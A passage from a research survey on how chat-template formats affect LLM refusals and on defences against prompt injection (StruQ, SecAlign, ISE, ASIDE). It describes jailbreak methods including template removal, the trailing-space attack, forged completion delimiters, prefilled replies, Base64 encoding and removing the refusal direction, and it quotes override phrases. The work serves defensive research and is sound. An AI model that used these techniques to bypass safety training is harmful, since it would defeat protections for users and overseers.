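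Budathoki and colleagues ran these tests mainly to study distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They trained the students on harmless instructions. Distillation in the chat template made all three students more harmful, and the increase was still 6 to 9 points without the boundary tokens. Without role markers, it shrank to 2 points on Llama, and the distilled Qwen was 3 points less harmful than the original. The original Qwen already gave harmful answers to nearly half the requests in that format, so it had fewer refusals to lose.

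The distilled Llama model even became safer when parts of the template were missing. Its rate fell from 39.75% with the full template to 25.75% without boundary tokens and 24.75% without role markers. Distillation may have taught it to comply mainly in the exact format used for training. However, two variants of the distillation loss gave rates of about 26% with the full template, so the apparent improvement may come from one unusually bad run.

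### Training in one format, testing in another

The same study compared students that learned from chat-formatted examples with students that learned the same material under plain headings, testing each group in both formats. The table shows how the share of harmful requests fulfilled on SORRY-Bench, another collection of such requests, changed relative to the original student in the same test format.

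| Student | Chat training, chat test | Chat training, plain test | Plain training, chat test | Plain training, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +4.1 points | +19.2 | +0.6 | +15.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +35.3 | +51.6 | +3.1 | +21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4.7 | +9.2 | −1.4 | +12.7 |

Training with plain headings weakened refusals under those headings but hardly affected them in the chat template. Training in the chat template weakened refusals in both formats. This difference would be expected if models learn to refuse in the chat template and refuse in other formats only because that habit carries over. Weakening refusals in the chat template would then weaken them elsewhere, but not the reverse. However, the students trained in the chat template also improved more at following instructions, so that training may simply have changed them more.

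Budathoki and colleagues looked for a matching change inside the models. For each layer, they took the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts and computed the direction between them,

*r* = (*h̄*_harmful − *h̄*_harmless) / ‖*h̄*_harmful − *h̄*_harmless‖.

The cosine similarity between this "refusal direction" before and after distillation, which is 1 if the direction has not changed, was at least 0.97 for plain training but between 0.53 and 0.75 for chat training. The harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, and the comparison used the chat template. A model trained on such prompts in that template would probably represent them differently anyway, which may explain part of the difference.

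The direction seems to influence refusals. In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction to the plain-trained students reduced compliance in all three. Removing the direction from the chat-trained students raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% on Gemma and from 20% to 55% on Qwen. Removing it lowered compliance on Llama, but only because nine of the 40 responses had become repetitive or irrelevant.

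Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found a similar dependence on format when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics. Their templates included one with only Llama's own instruction markers, one with plain headings inside those markers, and one with the markers and a system message asking for safe answers. The table shows how many of 400 direct harmful requests got a response that GPT-4 gave the worst possible score.

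| Fine-tuning template | Tested with markers only | Tested with headings inside markers | Tested with markers and safety message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Markers only | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Headings inside markers | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Markers and safety message | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

Each test template gave the least safe results on the model that had been fine-tuned with it. The safety message worked well on models fine-tuned on mathematics without it, but badly on the model fine-tuned with it. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety message and adding one afterwards, which lowered mathematical accuracy by about three and a half points in this experiment.

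### What the training loss leaves open

Let *T*(*m*) be the token sequence that the template *T* produces from a message *m*, and let *r* be a refusal. Safety training by supervised fine-tuning minimises the expected loss

*L*(*θ*) = E[−log *p*_θ(*r* | *T*(*m*))],

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over the harmful messages in the training data. For another format *T*′, the corresponding quantity is

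*L*′(*θ*) = E[−log *p*_θ(*r* | *T*′(*m*))].

Training never computes *L*′. Two models can have the same *L* and very different values of *L*′, and training would not favour the safer one. If the model refuses in the format *T*′, it does so because of how it generalizes.

Some generalization is likely, because the model uses the same parameters for every format. Suppose one small training step of size *η* makes a refusal more probable under *T*. To a first approximation, it changes the log-probability of the same refusal under *T*′ by

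*η* ∇log *p*(*r* | *T*(*m*)) · ∇log *p*(*r* | *T*′(*m*)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The product is positive if the same adjustments favour a refusal in both formats, close to zero if the two formats depend on unrelated adjustments, and negative if they conflict. The formula doesn't reveal which formats will be similar in this sense, because that depends on what the model learned before.

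If *r* is a helpful answer instead of a refusal, the same product also describes how harmless fine-tuning spreads a habit of complying from its own template to others. Results from Budathoki and colleagues suggest that this habit spreads more easily from the chat template to plain headings than in the other direction.

In practice, *T*′ may not be completely new to the model. Its post-training data, which developers rarely publish, could include several formats, and the web text used in earlier training contains many transcripts of chatbots refusing requests. A refusal in a foreign template therefore doesn't prove that the model generalized from safety training in its own template.

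### Four explanations and what they predict

The failures have four possible explanations. Without its template, a model might go back to continuing text like a base model. Its refusals might depend on the exact tokens of the template, or on the text looking like a turn in a dialogue. Or the failures might come from how safety training relates to the model's other training.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why jailbreaks work, describes two ways safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers also train models to predict text and follow instructions, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict with refusing. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because a model's abilities come from much broader data than its refusals, so it can understand requests in forms that safety training never covered.

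| Explanation | No template | Foreign template | Slightly wrong template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to text continuation | Fewer refusals, many non-answers | The same, unless the model recognises a conversation | Little change |
| Exact tokens | Refusals fail | Refusals fail | Refusals fail if a necessary token is missing |
| Any dialogue turn | Refusals fail | Refusals hold | Refusals hold |
| Competing objectives | Refusals fail if the format favours another opening | The same | The same |
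| Mismatched generalization | Harmful answers if the model understands the request | The same, if safety training didn't reach the format | Usually little change |

#### Return to text continuation

This explanation partly fits what happens when the template is missing. In the ChatBug experiments, many of Vicuna's responses were neither refusals nor harmful. But half of Llama-3's responses were harmful, so Llama-3 often understood the request and answered it.

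This explanation fits the added space badly, because Vicuna and Mistral still behaved like assistants, but without the refusals. Vicuna wrote orderly lists after the space, and Mistral solved mathematics problems almost as well as before.

#### Exact tokens

If refusals required the exact control tokens of the model's own template, every format without those tokens would be equally unsafe:

*P*(refusal | *T*′(*m*)) ≈ *P*(refusal | *m* alone).

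Llama-3's results contradict this. It gave harmful answers to half of the bare requests but to almost none of those in ChatML, even though both formats lacked its own control tokens. Mistral's results contradict it more clearly, because Mistral refused more often under foreign templates than under its own.

Exact tokens could still strengthen a refusal without being necessary for it. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the untuned Llama-2 model refused most direct requests in either format, but it gave the worst-rated kind of response to 2.75% of them when they used its own instruction markers and to 16.25% when they used only plain headings.

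#### Any dialogue turn

Llama-3 behaves much like a model that refuses whenever it recognises a request addressed to an assistant. Such a rule would also fit the evidence for role confusion, in which models identify speakers partly by style.

Lyu and colleagues sent Llama-2 the 520 requests from AdvBench under plain headings, without its instruction markers, and only one response received the worst score. In the ChatBug experiments, the same model gave harmful responses to 12.7% of the same requests when they were sent with no surrounding text. Different judges scored the two experiments, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a few ordinary words can restore most of the refusals.

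This explanation doesn't easily account for results from other models. Vicuna often failed to refuse in ChatML, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers in Vicuna's template about as often as without a template, and Qwen3 was more vulnerable with other models' templates than with no template. All these formats look like dialogues, as does Vicuna's own template with one extra space at the end.

#### Competing and mismatched objectives

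The added space is easiest to understand as a case of competing objectives. Text prediction favours a number after a lone space, safety training favours a refusal, and Vicuna produces the number. Llama-2 was apparently trained on replies that start with a space, so the two objectives didn't conflict.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested the idea by telling models how to begin their replies. GPT-4 complied with harmful requests when they asked it to start with a cheerful phrase that never precedes a refusal, but stopped complying when they changed the phrase to "Hello!". In another attack, they banned apologies and words such as "cannot". When they reversed those rules, for example by telling the model to consider apologising, it gave no forbidden answers. An attacker who prefills the reply gets the same effect without having to instruct the model.

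This agrees with the evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes these tokens as the trigger for the rest of a refusal.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt illustrated mismatched generalization with Base64, a code that represents text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to read it, presumably from web pages, and answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English. The researchers think safety training had probably never included such input, but they couldn't inspect the data. They also allowed no changes to the system message or the message history, so their attacks left the conversation's structure intact. Applying the idea to templates extends their work.

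Mismatched generalization is a plausible explanation when the template is missing, because a model can understand a bare question even if safety training never showed it one in that form. But the explanation fits almost any outcome, since one can say that safety training didn't carry over to ChatML if the model complies and that it did if the model refuses. To predict the outcome, one would need to know in advance how far a format is from the training data.

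One fairly clear implication is that a model's abilities should carry over to new formats better than its refusals do, but the evidence is mixed. With the added space, Mistral kept its mathematical ability and lost many of its refusals, as predicted. Contrary to the prediction, when Shen and colleagues tested Llama-3 with foreign templates, it scored worse on multiple-choice questions but still refused nearly all harmful requests.

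No single explanation covers all the models. Recognising a dialogue turn best explains the behaviour of Llama-3 and Mistral, and competing objectives best explain the effect of the space. Vicuna's and Qwen3's failures in foreign templates still need an explanation more specific to the format.

### The tokens just before the reply

Safety training may carry over to some formats and not others partly because some template tokens matter more than others. In a chat model, each position can draw only on what came before it, and the last position determines the first token of the reply, so information about a harmful request has to reach that position.

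Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that many chat models rely too heavily on information gathered in the "template region", the fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply, which makes them easier to jailbreak. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations at the assistant's header separate harmful from harmless content very clearly in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, gpt-oss and other models. Reinserting the header partway through a response produced a clearer separation the further the response had gone.

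These results help explain why a space at the end had such a large effect on Vicuna and a space anywhere else had none. They also suggest why removing the template is dangerous, since this removes the tokens that normally collect the evidence. They don't show what happens in another model's template, because its header may or may not collect the evidence too.

Lin and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the importance of the final token. The last position gives an earlier token with vector *q* the attention weight

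*A*(*q*) = exp(*s*ᵀ*Hq*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵀ*Hx*ⱼ),

where *s* is the vector of the added token, *H* combines the model's learned attention parameters, and the sum runs over all tokens *x*ⱼ, including the added one. They prove that, under certain conditions, some vector *s* makes this weight as small as one likes for every token that matters to the safety decision. Their construction chooses *s* so that *s*ᵀ*Hq* = 0 for all those tokens while *s*ᵀ*Hs* is very large. The added token then attends almost entirely to itself.

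The proof shows that a suitable vector exists, but it doesn't show that the vector for a space is suitable. It also covers only a single attention step and requires *H* to be positive definite, which isn't generally true of attention parameters in real models. The experiments with the position of the space are better evidence.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out what refusals depend on, researchers would have to control the format of the safety training. They could start with one base model and two invented dialogue templates, A and B. Post-training would include ordinary questions and answers in both templates, but refusals only in A. The model would then learn to hold conversations in B without ever being trained to refuse in it.

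If models refuse harmful requests in any dialogue turn, this model should also refuse them in B. If the mismatch between abilities and safety training matters most, the model should understand harmful requests in B and answer them. Testing a third template, C, which looks like a dialogue but never appears in training, would show whether training on harmless examples in B had itself weakened refusals there. Testing a wrapper of the same length with no speakers would show whether the model's response depends on the dialogue or only on having some text around the request.

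Swapping only the last few tokens between A and B would test the role of the template region. For each format, the researchers would also have to report refusals, harmful answers and non-answers separately, along with accuracy on harmless questions. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a safe model from one that had stopped answering.

The closest work from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of this design. Budathoki and colleagues trained models on harmless examples in one format and tested them in another. Models trained with plain headings complied with harmful requests more often, mainly when the test also used plain headings. This is what one would expect if practice without refusals makes a format less safe. But the models had already completed safety training on unknown data, so the experiment shows how refusals weaken in a format but not how models learn to refuse in it.

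Leong and colleagues and *Any-Depth Alignment* examined where trained models process information about harm, so they also don't explain the original training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization directly by combining attacks that a model resists individually. It extends the 2023 work on unusual requests but doesn't vary the template used for safety training.

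## Training and design changes that make roles harder to forge

A service can strip typed markers or sign its conversation histories without changing the model. Researchers have also tried changing the model so that text imitating a trusted role influences it less. Most of this work concerns prompt injection in applications where a developer writes the instruction and an outsider supplies the data. It is also relevant to jailbreaks that forge turns, because both attacks depend on the model attributing text to the wrong speaker.

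### Separate channels for instructions and data

Programmers prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same for language models, with the application passing the instruction and the data separately.

They were especially concerned with what they call completion attacks. Suppose a bookshop's software asks a model to summarise a customer's review. A dishonest customer adds four things to the review:

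1. a marker that appears to end the data and open the model's reply
2. an invented summary
3. a marker that appears to open a new instruction
4. an instruction to recommend one particular author.

The model then seems to have finished one task and received another. Meng and colleagues' dialogue injection uses the same layout inside a chat message.

StruQ's defence has three parts, the first of which is a set of reserved delimiters. The format it builds on separates the instruction, the data and the response with plain text made up of three hash marks, a word and a colon. StruQ replaces this text with five new control tokens. Each token's vector starts as a copy of the vector for the text it replaces, because fine-tuning was too short to learn a useful one from scratch.

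The second part is a filter, which deletes any string in the data that would produce one of the new tokens, along with any pair of hash marks. It repeats this until nothing changes, since deleting one string can join the text on either side into another string that must be deleted.

The third part is training, in which Chen and colleagues fine-tune a base model on ordinary instructions and answers. They leave half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they append another example's instruction to the data, and in the remaining quarter they also insert a fake reply and fake delimiters. Examples without data stay unchanged. The correct answer always responds to the original instruction. Because the injected instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, the model can't distinguish them by content and has to use their position.

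The tests used 208 tasks and an injected instruction to print a particular word. The table shows how often the model obeyed it.

| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction alone | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| With a command to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Completion attack, unrelated delimiters | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
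| Completion attack, real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP (automated) | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG (automated) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

On the undefended models, an injected instruction almost always failed by itself but almost always worked when the attacker added a forged reply with the right delimiters. StruQ stopped every manual attack in the table but not the automated ones, which tailor the injected text to each task.

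### Delimiters that are almost right

Since the filter only catches certain strings, Chen and colleagues also tried nine variations on the real delimiters. These had fewer hash marks, different capitalization, a missing space or colon, a typo, or a synonym. Completion attacks using these variations succeeded 61–93% of the time on the undefended models and at most 1% on the StruQ models.

One of their experiments suggests that the reserved tokens, which they credit for this, are not the cause. With the same training and filter but plain-text delimiters, the near misses still succeeded at most 1% of the time. The reserved tokens did improve general helpfulness slightly, raising the win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval from 66.0% to 67.6%.

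In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the effects of the tokens and the training more clearly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B with each type of delimiter, with and without injected instructions in the training data. The table shows how often a completion attack made the model print the attacker's word.

| Delimiters in the attack | Ordinary training, text delimiters | Ordinary training, reserved tokens | Injection training, text delimiters | Injection training, reserved tokens |
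|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| One hash mark | 90.4% | 92.3% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| First letter capitalised | 94.2% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 0.5% |
| Typing error | 92.8% | 89.9% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

Reserved tokens achieved almost nothing until the model had also practised ignoring injected instructions. With that practice, they removed nearly all the remaining successes.

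The two studies report different results for how well the training works with text delimiters. With one hash mark, the attack succeeded 34.6% of the time in Wu and colleagues' test and 1% of the time in StruQ's. StruQ's filter doesn't remove single hash marks, so it can't explain the difference. The studies also used different models and scoring methods. Wu and colleagues counted every response that contained the word, while Chen and colleagues read the responses and discarded false positives.

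### Training with many different delimiters

StruQ builds the fake delimiters in its training data by choosing at random from several bracket styles, speaker names and words for "instruction" and "response". The trained model also resisted the test delimiters, which came from a separate set it had never seen, at least when they appeared inside the data and the genuine template around them was intact.

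Chen and colleagues also tried changing the template itself by putting random delimiters around whole requests and training the model to reject these requests as invalid. The table compares this with placing fake delimiters only inside the data, for models with text delimiters and no filter. The last column gives the success rate of the strongest of six manual attacks.

| Training examples added | AlpacaEval | Strongest attack |
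|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 41% |
| Fake reply and delimiters inside the data | 66.1% | 3% |
| Wrong delimiters around the whole request | 60.3% | 70% |

After training on examples with wrong delimiters around the whole request, the model began to reject some ordinary requests and became easier to attack. A likely reason is that none of these examples had an injected instruction inside a correct template, so they didn't train the model to ignore one.

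This result is relevant to preventing format mismatches by training refusals in many templates. On its own, such training could teach the model to refuse because a template is unfamiliar, so the training data would also need harmless requests with helpful answers in the same random templates. StruQ's experiment did the opposite by rejecting every request in a wrong template. It also contained no safety training, so it doesn't show whether refusals of harmful requests would carry over to new templates. Brugere and colleagues' training with random openings applies a similar idea to the start of the reply.

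### Training on the answer to avoid

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer. In *SecAlign*, a later project with the same lead author, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ᴸ possible answers of length *L*, so making one answer more likely may do little to suppress another. SecAlign therefore also trains the model to make the attacker's desired answer less likely.

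Let *x* be an input with an injected instruction, *y*₊ the answer to the real instruction and *y*₋ the answer to the injected one. SecAlign minimises

*L* = −log σ(*β* log [*p*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − *β* log [*p*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]).

Here *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ a fixed copy from before training, and *β* a constant set to 0.1. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the wrong answer less likely. This method, direct preference optimization, usually relies on people to judge which of two answers is better. SecAlign doesn't need these judgments, because *y*₋ is the correct answer to the training example that supplied the injected instruction.

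On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the wrong answer was about −140 after StruQ's training and −300 after SecAlign's. The next table shows the success rate of the strongest automated attack on two instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

The manual attacks never succeeded against SecAlign in the main tests. The paper's abstract reports success rates below 10% for various injections, but GCG still succeeded 15% of the time on Llama-7B, which SecAlign's developers had to instruction-tune themselves. They also tried adding many examples of a model obeying injected instructions, as in many-shot jailbreaking, but this didn't help the attacker even on the undefended Llama-3.

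In training, the injected instruction always came at the end of the data, and the defence is weaker against instructions at the start. On SEP, a benchmark with about 9,000 different injected tasks, attacks on the SecAlign version of Llama-3 succeeded 6.5% of the time when the instruction was at the end of the data, 3.6% in the middle and 11.0% at the start. Wu and colleagues found a larger gap after StruQ-style training. A plain injected instruction worked 1% of the time at the end, but 32% of the time when the attacker put text at both the start and the end. The model had apparently learned, in part, to ignore the last instruction rather than any instruction in the data. Ye and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that found a similar shortcut when training always paired the same role with the same task.

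SecAlign's developers later used an improved version to build a 70-billion-parameter model, which they describe as more robust than existing industry solutions. Independent attackers have also targeted prompt injection defences based on fine-tuning, including in *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which discusses both StruQ and SecAlign. More generally, Ye and colleagues cite studies in which people and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect scores on fixed benchmarks.

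### Marking every token

Delimiters mark only the boundaries of a passage, and Wu and colleagues suspect that their influence fades over a long text. Their alternative, instructional segment embedding (ISE), adds information about the role to every token. In a standard model, a token *x* has the same vector *E*(*x*) whoever wrote it. ISE uses

*v* = *E*(*x*) + *S*(*h*),

where *h* is the token's role (system, user, data or output) and *S*(*h*) is a vector that the model learns for that role. There are only four such vectors, so the method adds very few parameters.

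*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector instead. An instruction token keeps its usual vector *E*(*x*), but a data token gets *R* · *E*(*x*), where *R* is a fixed 90-degree rotation. The rotation splits the vector's numbers into pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). Since *a* · (−*b*) + *b* · *a* = 0, a token's data vector is always at right angles to its instruction vector. ASIDE adds no parameters to learn.

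Typed text can't reproduce these marks because the surrounding software assigns the role according to where the text came from. The customer who writes the review chooses *x* but not *h*. Even a perfect copy of a user marker would receive the data version of each token. To get around this, an attacker would need a different token *x*′ whose data version resembles the instruction version of *x*:

*E*(*x*′) ≈ *E*(*x*) + *S*(user) − *S*(data) for ISE, or *R* · *E*(*x*′) ≈ *E*(*x*) for ASIDE.

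Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens that could stand in for control tokens in standard models, so searching for such substitutes would be a useful test of both designs.

#### What the measurements show

With ordinary training and reserved delimiters, ISE lowered the average success rate of four injection attacks from 49% to 34%. With text delimiters, it made no difference on average. In a model trained to ignore injections, ISE lowered the average success rate of attacks in unfamiliar positions from 17% to 10%. When another model automatically refined the attacks, success rates fell from 60% to 43%, from 87% to 65% and from 35% to 30%, depending on the training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

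Zverev and colleagues compared a standard model, ISE and ASIDE on six base models. All received ordinary instruction training with no attacks. On one set of injections based on StruQ's, the average success rate was 45.6% for the standard models and 28.1% for ASIDE. On a second set, less like StruQ's training data, it fell from 45% to 36%. ISE averaged 46.2% on the first set, about the same as the standard models, and 50.8% on the second, which was worse. (The paper's text describes a slight improvement on the second set, but its table doesn't show one.)

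The ASIDE averages combine very different results across models. On the first set, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3-8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Almost all the improvement on the second set came from Qwen3 and Mistral. Without them, the average would have gone from 50.2% to 49.4%. The standard Qwen3's results also varied widely between training runs, so part of Qwen3's improvement with ASIDE may be due to chance.

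To explain ASIDE's advantage over ISE, Zverev and colleagues trained classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by their activations. The classifiers were perfectly accurate for both methods at the input. In later layers, accuracy stayed higher with ASIDE than with the other methods, while with ISE it dropped to about the level of the standard model. This drop is a plausible reason for ISE's poor results in their study, but it doesn't explain why Wu and colleagues measured a clear benefit from ISE.

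The classifiers also show that a model can contain perfect information about roles and still not use it. ASIDE models followed more than a quarter of the injected instructions in the first set. They had not been trained to ignore such instructions, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with other defences.

### Forged text in a trusted channel

All four methods depend on software to separate trusted text from untrusted text. This is easy in an application that summarises reviews. It is harder in a chatbot, because the user's message is supposed to contain instructions and a jailbreak is an instruction from the user. Chen and colleagues state that neither StruQ nor SecAlign defends against jailbreaks. Zverev and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

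Role labels could strengthen a forged history. When a developer's program sends an invented assistant message or a prefilled reply, the software would label its tokens as model output, as it would for a real message. The service would still need a signed history or a ban on prefilling, and someone who runs the model's weights themselves can assign any labels.

Both teams that changed the embeddings tested what happens when the label is wrong. Zverev and colleagues gave injected instructions the instruction embedding instead of the data embedding, and ASIDE obeyed them almost twice as often. Wu and colleagues gave all the data the user's role vector, which raised the success rate of injections in three models. The wrong label was worse than no label in the model they had trained most heavily against injections, where the rate rose from 13% to 23%, compared with 16% for the same training without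 role vectors. In the other two models, the rate stayed below the rate without role vectors.

GPT-4o mini shows the same limit without special embeddings. OpenAI reportedly trained it to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. In SecAlign's tests, the model obeyed a tool result containing a command to ignore earlier instructions only 1% of the time. But when Meng and colleagues gave it an invented conversation, it produced harmful responses to 27.9% of requests. The two tests measured different behaviour, but training a model to rank roles does not train it to recognise a forged message that carries the assistant's own marker.

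These four methods look more promising against forged reasoning inside a user's message, because the software would label every token of it as the user's. A model that relied on the labels could reject the forgery even if it sounded like the model's own reasoning. None of the success rates for the four methods covers this attack. Researchers could test it by repeating Ye and colleagues' forgeries on an ISE or ASIDE model that reasons before answering.

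The closest evidence on jailbreaks comes from Wu and colleagues, who added well-known jailbreak prompts to harmful requests in single-turn conversations. ISE improved robustness in all six categories of request, by up to 18%, in a model trained without such attacks. Tests of this kind don't show that ISE would stop a forged turn.

### What the defences cost

| Method | Retraining | Change in general ability |
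|---|---|---|
| StruQ | All weights of a base model, three passes through the data | AlpacaEval 67.2% to 67.6% on Llama, 80.0% to 78.7% on Mistral |
| SecAlign | Under 0.5% of the weights; about eight GPU-hours for Llama-7B | No fall on AlpacaEval; 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge |
| ISE | All weights, three passes; a role label for every token | Within 1 point on AlpacaEval in one benchmark, up to 4 points higher in the other |
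| ASIDE | Fine-tuning, three passes; a role label for every token | Mostly minor, with a fall on one of two measures for Mistral |

StruQ can reduce a model's helpfulness more than it did in its own tests. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran the SEP benchmark, the model's helpfulness score without any attack was 18.9%, compared with 46.6% with SecAlign and 50% with no defense. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.1–2.1% of the time against StruQ and 3.6–11.0% against SecAlign. But the StruQ model often failed to follow the legitimate instruction too, so part of its security came from following fewer instructions overall.

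Only Wu and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals directly, using 691 harmless requests from real conversations. ISE made one model answer these requests about 10% more often and two others slightly less often. The other papers report general helpfulness, which would reveal frequent refusals but could miss rare ones.

SecAlign made Llama-3 more likely to treat instructions as text when asked to edit them. Training a model to ignore instructions in data might also have made it mishandle text that merely contains commands, such as a recipe that a user wants edited. SecAlign's developers tested this by asking Llama-3 to rewrite sentences that were themselves instructions and checking 50 responses. The undefended model treated the sentence as text to edit in 16% of cases, and the SecAlign version did so in 52%.

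Adding an example to the prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining. A single demonstration of a model ignoring an injected instruction cut the success rate of the strongest manual attack from 51% to 0.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 75% to 45% on Llama-7B.

SecAlign models also need exactly the prompt format used in training, and Chen and colleagues warn that performance may otherwise drop unpredictably. An application that builds its prompts slightly differently could lose both quality and protection, even without an attacker.
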